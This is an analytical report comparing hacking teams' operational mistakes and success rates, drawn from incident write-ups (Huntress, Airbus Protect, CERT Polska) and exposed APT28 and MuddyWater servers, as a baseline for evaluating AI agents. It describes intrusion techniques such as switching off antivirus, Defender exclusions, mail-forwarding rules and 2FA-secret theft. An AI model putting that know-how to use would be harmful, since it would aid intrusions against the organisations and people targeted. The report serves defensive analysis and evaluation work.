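# Operational Mistakes by State and Criminal Hacking Teams as a Reliability Baseline

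## Operator errors and how reliability is measured

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into someone else's computer systems, usually to steal information, extort money or cause damage. Intelligence services and criminal groups both carry out intrusions in teams. Members of these teams mistype commands, crash the machines they have broken into, reuse servers that investigators already know and leave their own files where anyone on the internet can read them, but many of the teams still achieve their aims.

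How often state and criminal hacking teams make mistakes, and how often they succeed anyway, provides a baseline for judging AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. An agent that fails at one step in ten may look harmless or formidable, depending on how often skilled people fail at the same steps. Here, an operator is whoever carries out the actions of an intrusion, whether a person or an AI agent. A campaign is a connected set of intrusions by one team with one goal, and it may last days or years.

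### How an intrusion proceeds

The best-known description of an intrusion comes from analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages, from researching the target to acting on the final objective. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. A slightly different set of four is most useful for sorting errors: entry, foothold, spread and goal.

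Entry is when the team first gets in, by exploiting a software flaw, logging in with a stolen password or tricking an employee. A foothold is lasting access, which the team gets by installing a program that contacts a command-and-control server, a machine the attackers use to direct the systems they have compromised. Spread means moving from the first computer to others, often by collecting more passwords on the way. The goal may be to copy documents, lock files for ransom or break something. Teams repeat these stages, and when an attempt fails they adjust and try again.

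State units divide this work much as a company would. In July 2018, US prosecutors indicted twelve Russian military intelligence officers over hacking during the 2016 election. The indictment described one department that sent deceptive emails and broke into networks, and another that developed and managed the malware. Officers of a second unit helped release the stolen documents.

Ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, often split the work between separate outfits. An access partner breaks in, for instance with a fake browser update, and passes the access to the group that carries out the attack. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), a summary of the Google-owned security firm's investigations, the median time from first entry to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant takes the drop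 as a sign that partners now prepare access for a particular group instead of selling it later. When an attack fails, the mistake may therefore not be the attacking group's own, since an access partner can set off an alarm that stops the attack before it starts.

Defenders track operators' actions through the records of their own systems. Mail filters and firewalls log messages and connections. Endpoint detection, software on a computer that records activity and raises alarms about suspicious behaviour, can capture the commands an operator runs. Audit logs list which account opened which file. But routers, remote-access gateways and the software that hosts virtual machines often cannot run endpoint detection, and some teams wipe the logs. Logs also expire. The standard practice is to keep them for 90 days, but in Mandiant's cases, intrusions with the stealthy program BRICKSTORM had an average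 dwell time (the time between first compromise and detection) of 393 days. The record of operator errors is therefore most complete for recent activity on ordinary office computers and least complete for the devices that patient espionage teams prefer.

### Four classes of error

A failed action is a single step, such as a command or an exploit attempt, that does not do what the operator intended. After a recoverable error, the campaign can still reach its goal. A campaign-ending error causes the team to lose access or fail to reach its goal. An exposure error reveals who the attackers are or how they work, whether or not it stops them. It is a lapse of operational security (opsec), the practices a team uses to keep its identity, tools and plans hidden.

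An invented case illustrates the definitions. A team sets out to copy turbine designs from an engineering firm. One member registers a web domain for the command-and-control server, using an email address he once used on a gaming forum. In the first week the operator logs in with an employee's stolen password, mistypes a folder name, gets an error message and types it again. In the second week a password-collecting tool crashes a file server. The firm's technicians blame old hardware and restart it, and the team comes back through another computer it had already compromised. In the fifth week the operator starts to copy the designs, but sends them to a server that a security company had publicly identified after the team used it against an earlier victim. The firewall blocks the transfer and raises an alarm. Within a day the technicians have closed every way in, and the team has none of the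 designs. Four years later someone leaks the gaming forum's user list, an investigator matches the email address to a name, and prosecutors charge the man who registered the domain.

The mistyped folder name was a failed action with a trivial recovery. The crash was also a failed action, and it was a recoverable error because the team got back in. Reusing the server was both a campaign-ending error and an exposure error, because it ended the campaign and tied the attempted theft to the earlier victim. The email address was an exposure error from the day of the registration, although the registration worked as intended, did the campaign no harm, and had consequences only four years later.

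The categories overlap by design because they describe different things. "Failed action" describes the result of one step, "recoverable" and "campaign-ending" describe what happened to the campaign, and "exposure" describes what outsiders can learn. Only "recoverable" and "campaign-ending" are mutually exclusive. Because "failed action" refers only to a step's result, it need not involve a mistake. If an operator reasonably tries an exploit against a machine that turns out to be patched, the step still counts as a failure.

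Exposure errors are also awkward because some are closer to calculated risks than to slips. *Mistakes by Threat Actors Lead to Disruption, Not Just Better Blocking*, a SecurityWeek column by Landon Winkelvoss of the security firm Nisos, lists plain lapses, such as forgetting to switch on the connection that hides an attacker's location. It also lists reusing email addresses and certificates, which attackers do partly to save money, because setting up servers securely is hard and expensive. Hutchins and colleagues go further, arguing that attackers must reuse tools and servers for an intrusion to be economical. A team that reuses a server ten times and loses it once may therefore have made the right decision.

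The crash exposes the scheme's main weakness. The team could recover because the technicians misread the crash and because the team had a second way in. On a better-watched network, the same crash would have ended the campaign. Safety engineers met this problem decades ago in human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people err at technical tasks. The field's standard handbook, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann drafted in 1980 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns against equating an error with its consequences. In their example, an operator knocks over a cup of coffee in a control room. The error is the same whether the coffee happens to land on the floor or on the control panel. A count of recoverable errors in intrusions therefore reflects the victims' attentiveness as well as the attackers' skill.

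Safety engineers call errors like the forum address latent errors. In the NRC training course *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Kelly and Boring (2009) distinguish latent errors, which leave an unnoticed weakness in place long before anything goes wrong, from active errors, which trigger an accident immediately. They conclude that latent errors contribute to accidents at least as much as active ones. That finding comes from power plants and may not carry over to hacking, but it is still a good reason not to call an error harmless just because the campaign succeeded.

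### The reliability of a step and of a campaign

Per-action reliability is the share of single actions that work as intended. Campaign reliability is the share of started campaigns that reach their goal. Suppose the operator in the invented case took 400 actions and 40 of them failed. Per-action reliability was 90%, but the campaign failed. Another team might fail at half its commands and still steal the designs. The two measures can differ because most failures cause only a few seconds' delay while a few ruin the campaign, and because an operator can usually try again.

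Defenders sometimes stress the opposite point. In the model of Hutchins and colleagues, an intruder must get through every stage, so one successful block stops the attempt. Their example is a campaign of three attempts over seven months. In March the attackers reused an exploit from December but changed how they packaged and delivered it, which got them past some of the earlier defences. Defenders still stopped all three attempts. The example supports both views, because a single failure is enough to stop an attempt, but attackers who keep trying need to succeed only once. Each failure, however, teaches the defenders something about the next attempt.

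Errors also cluster. Swain and Guttmann imagine a technician who calibrates two gauges, with a 5% chance of error on each considered alone. The chance of error on the second might be 20% if the technician gets the first wrong, but 4% if the first goes well. An operator who has misunderstood a victim's network will likewise tend to fail at several commands in a row, so multiplying per-action figures does not give the reliability of a whole campaign. This arithmetic is relevant to the comparison with AI agents, which evaluators often grade on whole tasks instead of steps. They use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

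### Errors and opportunities for error

Per-action reliability rests on a definition that Swain and Guttmann set down in the NRC handbook:

error rate = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

The reliability of a task is one minus this rate. Voska and O'Brien (1984), in *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports*, distinguish the rate at which people have erred in the past from the probability that they will err next time, which analysts estimate from the rate. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018) draws on American and European safety agencies to put the probability of human error between 0.001 and 0.1, depending on the task, and mostly below 0.01 in safety-critical work. These figures describe people with training, written procedures and equipment they knew. An intruder works in a stranger's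 network, so the formula still applies to hacking, but the figures are a poor yardstick for it.

The number of opportunities for error is hard to establish, even in a regulated industry. Luckas and Hall (1981), in *Initial Quantification of Human Errors Associated with Reactor Safety System Components*, found 45 reported human errors with valves and pumps at 64 American reactors over three years. The reports did not include how many times anyone had operated a valve or a pump correctly, so Luckas and Hall had to estimate that number. They assumed, for example, that each safety pump ran ten times a year, nine for monthly tests while the reactor was running and once in normal use. They also used diagrams of seven plants to represent all 64. They counted only reported errors, which probably made the rates too low. These problems persist. Park, Kim and Jung (2018) had to develop a framework to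 estimate the number of opportunities from investigation reports at Korean plants, and *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) acknowledges that formal reports probably under-represent difficulties that operators resolve before they become serious enough to report.

Error rates are harder to estimate for hacking teams than for nuclear plants. An engineer can use a plant's test schedule to estimate how often someone touched a pump, but hacking teams have no such record, or don't share one. Failures are also easier to see than successes. The O'Reilly textbook chapter *On Fumbling* explains that employees receive the addresses they need, while attackers have to guess, steal or scout for them, and defenders look for large numbers of wrong guesses. An operator who logs in with a stolen password and opens the right folder at once looks like an employee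 at work. The record therefore captures more of the errors than the successes, which makes attackers look clumsier than they are. Missing logs have the opposite effect, because they hide errors as well. Which effect is larger probably varies from case to case, and investigators can't tell without a full record of the session.

The same gap affects measures of campaign reliability. The denominator is every campaign begun, but a campaign stopped by a spam filter may never get a name. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) defines a campaign as a set of "impactful" intrusions, so the 83 campaigns that Google's analysts began tracking in 2025 had already achieved something before they were counted. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, in which 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, covers only incidents that organisations noticed and were willing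 to report. Both kinds of selection can distort estimates of success.

No single kind of evidence gives both the number of errors attackers make and the number of actions they attempt. Incident telemetry, the records from victims' systems and the security firms that monitor them, captures failed commands as they happen but seldom the whole session. Attackers' own files come closer to a full count because they may include a shell history, a file of the commands a user typed. Investigators find such files through leaks or in open directories, server folders that anyone on the internet can list and download, so they learn most about the teams that failed to guard their files. Court records link errors to names and dates, but sometimes years later and only for people whom prosecutors charged. Post-mortems of failed operations can show how a crash or a faulty program affected the operation's goal.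 In experiments with penetration testers, professionals who break into systems with the owner's permission, researchers can log every step, but the testers don't risk arrest or the loss of months of work. Outcome statistics count campaigns instead of commands, and mostly cover campaigns that somebody noticed.

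## Failed commands recorded during intrusions

In November 2025, someone broke into three companies whose computers the security firm Huntress monitors. Huntress' *Trial, Error, and Typos* traces the intrusions through endpoint detection, web server logs and Windows event records. It attributes all three to one attacker or group because the methods, file names and internet addresses overlap. Each time, the attacker apparently got in through a flawed web page that let outsiders run commands on the server.

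### Three linked intrusions

The first victim was a residential development firm. On 6 November the attacker checked which account the commands were running under, listed the server's users and network connections, and tried to download a malicious program. Windows Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus software, blocked the download. The attacker then got a different program onto the server by a route not recorded in the logs. Huntress counted three attempts to launch it before the attacker succeeded. Soon afterwards, defenders cut the server off from the network.

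The attacker recovered from the blocked download and the failed launches. Huntress traces the isolation to the first command, an account check that worked as intended but set off an alert. A count of failed commands would therefore leave out the command that did the most damage to the attack.

The firm took some time to review the faulty page, and on 1 December the attacker came back through it. This time Defender labelled the malware potentially unwanted but took no action for almost 48 hours, until, after an update, it quarantined the file. On 8 December the attacker returned by the same route and installed a renamed copy of a legitimate remote-control tool, which defenders removed. In just over a month, the attacker had lost a foothold on the same server three times. The attacker could regain access after the first two losses because the faulty page was still exploitable, which had little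 to do with the attacker's skill.

On 17 November, the attacker used a different method at a manufacturer. About 30 seconds after launching a first program, the attacker told Defender to ignore the folders where the rest of the malware would go, then checked the setting. Huntress thinks the attacker had learned from the blocked download eleven days earlier. The attacker then installed a remote-control program as a Windows service, which Windows can start automatically, and named it after Windows Update. The service failed to start, and failed again 19 seconds later. On 25 November, the attacker repeated almost the same steps with the same files at a company that provides shared business services, and the service failed there too.

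The attacker corrected one failure but repeated another. The second attempt to start the service suggests that someone had noticed the first failure, but the attacker used the same setup eight days later. The attacker also didn't apply the lesson about Defender to the first victim. Huntress found no sign of an attempt to change Defender's settings there, even in December, and Defender eventually caught the malware. Different members of a team may have handled different victims, but one person working from separate notes for each victim would leave much the same evidence.

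Huntress concludes that the attack chain ultimately failed when the service did, but the service failure may not have been a campaign-ending error. The service was meant to provide lasting access, but the attacker could still have returned through the web page, as happened with the first victim. Huntress also detected both intrusions at around the same time, so the failed service may not have affected how they ended. It was certainly a failed action, and the attacker didn't fix it. Reusing internet addresses and file names was an exposure error because it let Huntress connect the three cases.

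### Mistakes in attacks that succeeded

That same month, Huntress investigated a ransomware attack in which the intruders made at least as many mistakes and still reached their goal. The victim installed Huntress's software only after Warlock ransomware, which first appeared in June 2025, had hit its network. Huntress's *Velociraptor Misuse, Pt. II* therefore relies heavily on Windows event logs.

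The intruders controlled the victim's computers through Velociraptor, a legitimate tool that investigators use to examine compromised machines. They also tried to install software that would create a tunnel through Cloudflare, an internet company whose traffic many filters allow. Defender quarantined the software three times. An intruder then logged in to the machine and switched Defender off, and the fourth installation worked.

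Another command was supposed to open a connection with OpenSSH, a remote-login program that the machine apparently didn't have. About twelve seconds later the intruder checked whether the connection existed, and shortly afterwards tried to read the log file that the command should have written. This last step may well have worked, because the intruder was using PowerShell, a Windows command environment that accepts the Unix command they typed as shorthand for its own. Huntress assumes that the step failed too, because the intruder used a Unix command on a Windows machine.

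On another computer, the intruder tried twice to create a user account and left out the same necessary option both times. The third attempt included the option, and the event log confirms that it worked.

The intruders could recover from all of these failures. They also made errors that exposed them, which didn't stop them either. Their workstation name matched one the Singapore government had published in August, and their tunnel carried an account label Huntress had seen in a September break-in at an agricultural business. A week after the intruders had spread through the network, someone at the victim ran a decryption program, and Defender quarantined that too.

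A related intrusion went more smoothly for the attackers but achieved less. On 15 September, attackers using the same download server as in the agricultural case broke into a managed service provider, a company that runs other firms' IT. They installed Velociraptor in a single step through a server that was still unpatched, although Huntress had warned the provider about it in July. Huntress describes no mistakes by the attackers, but it was already monitoring the machine and contained the intrusion. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the clearest difference is that Huntress was monitoring the provider's machine from the start and arrived late in the agricultural case.

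Warlock's operators can also tolerate losing a connection. Trend Micro, another security firm, analysed an incident in January 2026 in which the operators had several redundant command-and-control channels. They spent 15 days inside the network before running their ransomware, so a few failed installations made little difference.

The intruder in Huntress' *ReadText34 Ransomware Incident*, a September 2024 case, worked much faster. The first login failed because the intruder misspelled "administrator", and a successful login followed more than a minute and a half later. The intruder then crashed the machine's security software but failed to load a second program meant to run deep inside Windows. The ransomware encrypted the files anyway, less than 20 minutes after the first alerts.

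### Theft before containment

An error can end one part of a campaign after another part has succeeded. In July 2025 the ransomware group Devman 2.0 broke into an organisation's older IT systems. The group normally steals data before encrypting it, so it can demand money both for unlocking the files and for keeping them private. *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026), by Airbus Protect, the security firm that responded, shows that the group stole the data but failed to encrypt it.

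The intruders logged in through the organisation's VPN at 10:56 UTC on 12 July. An hour later they had taken administrator passwords from a server's memory. Their exploit against the backup software failed because the organisation had already patched the flaw. They had more success reading files they found, including an internal audit of the network's weaknesses and a spreadsheet of passwords. By 21:08 that day, they had copied gigabytes of data to a cloud storage service.

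The group then stayed for three more days. They scanned more of the network, searched mailboxes for the word "password" and created an administrator account that looked like part of the firewall's backup system. On the fourth day they tried to log in to more than 50 computers. They also installed a remote-control program that they had misconfigured, and every attempt to run it failed. Another, which they had put in place on the first day, never ran. Finally, they started a second data transfer from the first machine they had compromised, using the same tool as before. Endpoint detection raised the alarm, and responders isolated the affected machines before the group could deploy its ransomware.

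The transfer method that had worked on the first day thus ended the intrusion on the fourth. The organisation had installed endpoint detection on only some of its computers. Airbus Protect concludes that the attackers first benefited from these gaps and later put their tools on a monitored computer. It also says that the failed remote-control programs led to detection, so the second transfer may not be the only cause. Either way, the error ended the campaign only if the group needed encryption to achieve its goal. If stolen data was enough for extortion, the group already had what it needed.

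Devman's operator also made mistakes that left evidence behind. Responders found the username and password for the cloud storage account in a settings file, along with a log of the passwords the attackers had stolen. They recovered other tools from the Windows Recycle Bin. Airbus Protect couldn't tell whether the attackers had forgotten the settings file or had run out of time once the isolation began. It rates the operator's technical skill as low to medium.

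Intruders corrected more mistakes in a longer intrusion from May 2024. *From a Single Click* (2025), by The DFIR Report, a group that publishes detailed reconstructions of intrusions, covers nearly two months inside one network. A user had opened a malicious file posing as a tax form. On the third day, the intruders found an administrator's password in a file left over from an automated Windows installation.

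On the fourth day the intruders tried to start their software on a domain controller, a server that manages an organisation's user accounts, but it did not run. They switched to another administration tool, which failed because they had forgotten the option that accepts its licence terms. They added the option and got in, and within minutes they had spread to a file server and a backup server. Later they tried to set up an extra channel from a second domain controller, but their own command-and-control server rejected the connection, and they continued with the channels they had.

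The intruders saved a list of the organisation's users in a file that they didn't have permission to open. They moved the file between folders, changed its settings, changed its owner twice, and finally reset its permissions. Later that day they listed the network's users again.

After a pause of about two weeks, the intruders came back on the twentieth day to steal data from the file server. The first transfer failed because they typed an extra colon after a drive name. The second failed because their settings file contained an incomplete username. They replaced the file three minutes after creating it, and the transfer then ran for 9 hours and 46 minutes. The two mistakes delayed them by a few minutes in a campaign that lasted almost two months. The DFIR Report found no ransomware before the victim evicted the intruders.

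### What retrying can fix

Operators correct their own slips quickly. In January 2026, an operator who had broken into an Israeli company mistyped a command and corrected it three seconds later, then misspelled "administrators" and corrected it after ten. Huntress' *Clearing the Water* matches the intrusion to MuddyWater, a group with links to Iran's intelligence ministry. The operator took longer over a malware problem. They launched the malware, checked that it was running, tested whether the command-and-control server was reachable, and launched the malware again about 17 minutes after the first attempt.

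Obstacles the victim sets up usually take longer to get past. *A Peek Into Muddled Libra's Operational Playbook*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a September 2025 intrusion by the criminal group Muddled Libra, also known as Scattered Spider. The group copied data from the victim's database to a virtual machine, a simulated computer it had created inside the victim's network. The victim had blocked the common file-sharing sites, so the attackers spent hours trying one after another and searching for sites that didn't require registration. They also had trouble opening a mailbox in the browser, so they looked for an older version of Outlook, read Reddit threads, installed Office and then searched for reasons Outlook was downloading emails slowly. About 15 hours after gaining access to the virtual machine, they were still exploring the network.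 The victim's security team cut them off before they could delete the machine and the evidence on it.

Retrying didn't help the state-level attackers who tried to destroy data at a large Polish heat and power plant on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, traces suspicious activity at the plant back to March. When the attackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys files, endpoint security software detected it changing decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The same day, they tried a new version that left out the final shutdown and added a five-second pause but overwrote files in almost the same way, and it failed too. They then overwrote parts of some server disks directly and tried to reconfigure others.

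The campaign did better at some of its other targets. At a smaller plant, the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The outage was short and didn't interrupt heating, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers also cut communications between at least 30 wind and solar farms and the grid operators. That part of the attack seems to have been partly automated, and it was less persistent than the attack on the large plant. It damaged devices in order of network address, and when it failed at one address, it didn't continue to the next ones in that part of the network.

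Groups can also adapt by typing less. The security firm ESET found that MuddyWater deliberately avoided live typed sessions in a campaign from September 2024 to March 2025. ESET describes such sessions as noisy and "often characterized by mistyped commands". Ten months after that campaign ended, an operator apparently from the same group mistyped commands while working by hand at the Israeli company. As in Huntress's three linked intrusions, the change of method didn't become permanent.

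### Why the logs give no error rate

None of these incident reports compares the number of failed commands with the number of successful ones, so none gives a figure for per-action reliability. Experiments with penetration testers come closer to providing one.

The intruder's success rate in the Warlock case depends on whether one counts attempts or completed tasks. Huntress reports that three of four tunnel installations failed, as did two of three attempts to create an account on one machine. But the intruder stopped as soon as each task worked, and anyone who does that will record one success and any number of failures. The success rate per attempt was 25% for the tunnel and 33% for the account, although the intruder completed both tasks. An evaluator would therefore make an AI agent look worse than it was by grading it on single commands and comparing it with human teams graded on whether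 they eventually completed the task.

A short log excerpt can mislead even when no entries are missing. *Operation Wocao* (van Dantzig and Schamper, 2019), a report from the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, reproduces web server records of a Chinese espionage group at work. Defenders had just removed the hidden pages through which the group sent its commands. The operators sent five ordinary commands in under two minutes, got no useful reply, and finally typed a Chinese swear word. Their failure rate was 100%, but only because the pages were gone. The same group had broken into dozens of organisations and largely escaped public notice.

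Logs are also a more reliable record of whether a command started than of whether it worked. Huntress had to guess the result of the Unix command. The DFIR Report inferred that the first attempt on the domain controller had failed, since the software never appeared there. Analysts then choose which commands to publish. Huntress prints an excerpt of the MuddyWater timeline partly to point out its typos, so the share of typos in the excerpt is a poor estimate of the share in the whole session.

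The choice of cases probably also makes mistakes look more common than they are. Huntress wrote about the three November intrusions to challenge the idea that attackers follow a seamless plan, which intrusions without mistakes would not have done. The DFIR Report sells access to its May 2024 case as a training exercise. Both had good reason to pick intrusions with plenty to explain.

Security firms also see only their own customers, and often only some of a customer's machines. Unit 42's account of Muddled Libra covers a single machine. In the September 2024 ransomware case, Huntress could properly examine only the affected computer, and it describes its view of the network as "extremely limited". In one exception, Huntress could observe an attacker's own computer because the attacker had installed its monitoring software.

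Monitoring makes an intrusion easier both to reconstruct and to stop, so investigators are likely to have the fullest logs for attacks that defenders interrupted and only fragments for many of those that succeeded. Huntress had sensors in place for the three linked break-ins and cut each of them short, but it reached the Warlock victim after the ransomware had run. The May 2024 intrusion is an exception because it was both long and well documented.

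## What attackers' exposed servers and leaked files show

A victim's logs cover only the victim's side of an intrusion, and they often end when defenders step in. Attackers also build tools, receive stolen files and keep notes on servers they rent. Researchers can see this material when a team leaves a server open or somebody leaks its files. It sometimes includes the attackers' own record of what worked, and it can show whether a team changed anything after outsiders found the team.

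### The APT28 server

On 13 January 2026 the security firm Hunt.io captured an open directory on a rented server in Phoenix, Arizona. Hunt.io's *Operation Roundish* (2026) links the server to APT28, also called Fancy Bear, which the American and British governments say is part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

The directory contained 61 files, among them a nearly complete kit for stealing email from Roundcube, a widely used webmail program. If a victim opened a malicious message, hidden code copied the inbox and sent mail, collected saved passwords and set the mail server to forward all new messages to the attackers. The directory also held the command-and-control program, documents stolen from victims and an operator's shell history, which shows the operator testing the connection to the mail server of Ukraine's State Migration Service.

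The listing came from a simple web server included with the Python programming language. It shows visitors every file in the folder where it runs. The operator regularly started such servers to deliver attack programs to other machines. The exposure therefore probably happened because someone successfully used a server for this routine step and then left it running.

The files also contain ordinary slips. The operator misspelled "service" in the name of a file meant to keep malware running. The developer had scrambled the working version of the email-stealing code to hide its purpose, but the forwarding address was readable. Hunt.io thinks someone added the address afterward. Neither slip would have stopped the code from working.

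By default, the usual Linux shell's history saves the text of each command but not its time or result, so a reader has to infer failures from corrections and repeats. The APT28 operator repeatedly started programs that wait for hacked machines to connect back, using dozens of different network ports. Hunt.io interprets this as a sign of many simultaneous targets, but some of the repeats could just as well be retries after a connection failed. The history also mainly covers what the operator typed on the attack server, so it leaves out some of what happened on victims' machines.

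### What the attackers' own logs counted

Ctrl-Alt-Intel, a group of British and American researchers, then found a second open directory on the same server and described it in *FancyBear Exposed* (2026). According to VPNCentral's *Fancy Bear server exposure reveals stolen credentials*, the server held more than 2,800 stolen emails, over 240 sets of credentials and about 11,500 addresses from victims' contact lists.

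The exposed server also held a log of successes and failures for a single step of the attack, which incident reports almost never contain. The code tried to steal the secret that a victim's phone uses to generate two-factor login codes, and recorded each result. HEAL Security's *FancyBear Server Exposure Reveals Stolen Credentials, 2FA Secrets and NATO-Linked Targets* reports 516 log entries, of which 256 contained a secret and 260 contained the message "nokey", a success rate of just under 50%.

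The 516 entries came from only 108 addresses, so many must be repeats, perhaps because the code ran again when a victim reopened a message. HEAL Security nonetheless treats the 256 successes as 256 accounts. The 260 failures reflect missing two-factor logins, not operator errors. Those accounts had no second factor to steal, and they were easier to enter because they needed only a password.

The kit also logged attempts to create forwarding rules, with one code for success and another for failure. HEAL Security reports 140 rules but not the number of failed attempts, so the success rate for that step is unknown.

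The campaign did well at what probably mattered to the attackers, which was getting into inboxes. Satter (2026), who reviewed the data for Reuters, reports at least 284 compromised inboxes between September 2024 and March 2026. More than 170 belonged to Ukrainian prosecutors and investigators, and 67 to the Romanian Air Force. The data also lists the head of Ukraine's asset recovery agency as a victim, but she said the hackers had not reached the agency's internal systems or databases (The Record, *Ukraine confirms suspected APT28 campaign targeting prosecutors, anti-corruption agencies*). Both accounts could be true, since attackers can read someone's email without getting into a database.

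The team's identification as APT28 is less certain. Hunt.io has medium-high confidence in it, based on similarities to an earlier webmail campaign that ESET had documented. It counts 14 shared techniques, but its own comparison marks four of them as new. Seven of the other ten are close matches on unusual methods. Two outside researchers who reviewed Ctrl-Alt-Intel's work agreed that the hackers had ties to Moscow. However, Matthieu Faou of ESET told Satter that he could not verify APT28's involvement, and Feike Hacquebord of the security company TrendAI disputed it. A Ukrainian official told The Record that all indications pointed to APT28.

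### More than 500 days on a known address

The open directory followed an earlier exposure error by the team on this server. HEAL Security says that CERT-UA, Ukraine's national incident response team, publicly tied the server's address to the group in September 2024, and that the group kept using it for over 500 days.

The month appears to be wrong, but the length of time is right. *Russian Cyber Operations*, by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency responsible for CERT-UA, says CERT-UA investigated a Roundcube attack in September 2024 and linked it to APT28 with medium confidence. Zahorulko's *UAC-0001 aka APT28 Attack Detection* dates the public alert to 25 October. Beyond Identity's *I’m Not a Robot reCAPTCHA Trojanized by Russian Hackers* reproduces the alert's list of technical traces, which includes the server's address. Hunt.io published its findings 502 days after the alert, and the hackers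 were still breaking into inboxes in the month of publication.

The alert therefore did not stop the operation. One reason may be that publishing an address protects only the organisations that block it. The attackers also relied less on their server once a forwarding rule was in place, because the victim's own mail server then sent copies of new messages directly to an ordinary encrypted email account. Hunt.io points out that the rule would survive a password change and even the loss of the command-and-control server in Phoenix.

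The files don't show whether the team decided that moving wasn't worth the trouble or nobody on it read the alert. Staying eventually hurt the team, because evidence of 18 months of theft built up on the same server, where anyone who looked could see it. By April 2026 journalists had the names of victims, and agencies in Kyiv were checking their mailboxes. That kind of exposure can make a source useless to an espionage team even if no one touches the server.

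### Iranian teams that carried on

On 4 March 2026, twelve days before its APT28 report, Ctrl-Alt-Intel published files from an exposed server in the Netherlands belonging to MuddyWater, the Iranian group whose typing errors Huntress had recorded that January. The researchers recovered three custom command-and-control programs, according to SOC Prime's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026). SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) lists targets in Israel, Jordan, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and the United States.

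The exposed server's files linked MuddyWater directly to Tsundere, a botnet program whose source code a Russian-speaking criminal had offered for sale. k3yp0d (2026), a researcher with access to the security firm SentinelOne's data, argues in *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can’t See Clearly* that MuddyWater used criminal tools so that its spying would pass for ordinary crime. The exposure weakened that disguise and gave defenders a reason to reopen any such cases they had closed as minor infections.

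MuddyWater does not seem to have stopped after the exposure. k3yp0d's timeline of public reports continues for more than two months afterwards. On 12 May the security firm Symantec described a MuddyWater intrusion that involved the tunnelling tool, and a variant of the password stealer, that ESET had found in the group's 2024–2025 campaign. Reports can appear months after the events they describe, so the timeline can't show exactly what the group did in the weeks after 4 March, but it suggests that MuddyWater saw no need to replace its tools.

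A different Iranian group, which IBM calls ITG18, has repeatedly left servers open. *New Research Exposes Iranian Threat Group Operations* (Wikoff and Emerson, 2020) describes more than 40 gigabytes of the group's files, which IBM's researchers found on a badly configured server in May 2020. The files included almost five hours of screen recordings, apparently made to train new operators. The recordings show an operator logging in to email accounts with stolen passwords and exporting contacts, photos and stored files.

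The recordings also show that when a login failed because the account required a second factor, the operator moved on to the next set of credentials without retrying. This was probably sensible for a team with a long list of stolen passwords. It makes ITG18 look less persistent than the intruders in the incident logs, who often repeated a command until it worked. The difference may be due to the task, since an intruder already inside a network has no such list of alternatives.

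ITG18 also kept working after IBM published its findings. In an August 2021 follow-up, IBM reported that the group had since stolen about 120 gigabytes of data from roughly 20 people, most of them connected to Iran's reformist movement. IBM could describe these thefts partly because the group was still leaving its files in the open.

Losing a server to the police is more serious than having strangers read it. Check Point's *The Server Seizure That Affects Also Iran’s Cyber Operations* discusses the seizure of WorkTitans, a hosting company whose servers Iranian groups had used. But Check Point cautions that the most durable threats rarely depend on any single point. A team that rents servers from several companies can lose one and keep operating from the others.

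### Longer records of daily work

Researchers see most open directories at only one point in time, but the security firm Group-IB had 14 months of shell history in a case it calls DarkLunnen. It recovered only 35 of 457 files, about 8%, and did not attribute the activity to any known group.

The command history shows what the operator attempted, but without the missing files it is often impossible to tell whether a command worked. A command that starts a script looks the same in the history whether the script was sound or broken. Without an attribution, it is also hard to check the commands against victims' logs, where their effects would show up.

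In 2025, an attacker installed Huntress's monitoring software on their own computer. They had been looking into another security product, saw an advertisement for Huntress and signed up for a trial. Huntress recognised the computer's name from earlier incidents and examined the machine, including its browser history.

The history showed months of preparation, with some very long working days. The attacker researched companies to target, used a translation service, looked for phishing tools and automated parts of the work with AI tools. Little of this would appear in a victim's logs. An hour of silence between two failed commands might mean the operator had given up for the day or was reading about the problem, as the Muddled Libra intruders did when they searched for help with Outlook. Counts of failed commands leave out this work, which an AI agent would also have to do or have someone else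 do.

Installing the software was a mistake that severely exposed the attacker, but it gave Huntress no control over the attacker's other machines. Huntress could use what it learned to protect its own customers. Others on the attacker's list were no safer unless they acted on what Huntress published.

### Which mistakes teams correct

Tomer Bar, a researcher at the security firm SafeBreach, surveyed the operational security of several hacking groups from the Middle East to East Asia. One of his three working assumptions was that groups do not always fix security holes they already know about. The APT28 server and ITG18's repeated open directories both fit this assumption well.

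Some groups do learn, however, and Bar helped document one of them, an Iranian espionage group called Infy. In 2016, Bar and other researchers at Palo Alto Networks helped redirect the web domains Infy used, which cut the group off from most of its victims. The next year Infy returned with new malware that checked for a digital signature before accepting a server. Researchers could still register some of the domains the malware contacted and see victims connecting, but they could no longer take control.

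Infy had lost access to its victims in 2016, while APT28 and ITG18 had lost only their secrecy. Teams may be quick to repair a fault that cuts off their access and slow to repair one that only embarrasses them. Three groups are too few to establish this, and Infy may have had more careful managers. But it would explain why the operators in incident logs correct a mistyped command within seconds while an open server can stay open for months. Operators see an error message when they mistype a command, but nothing on their screen changes when a stranger downloads the shell history.

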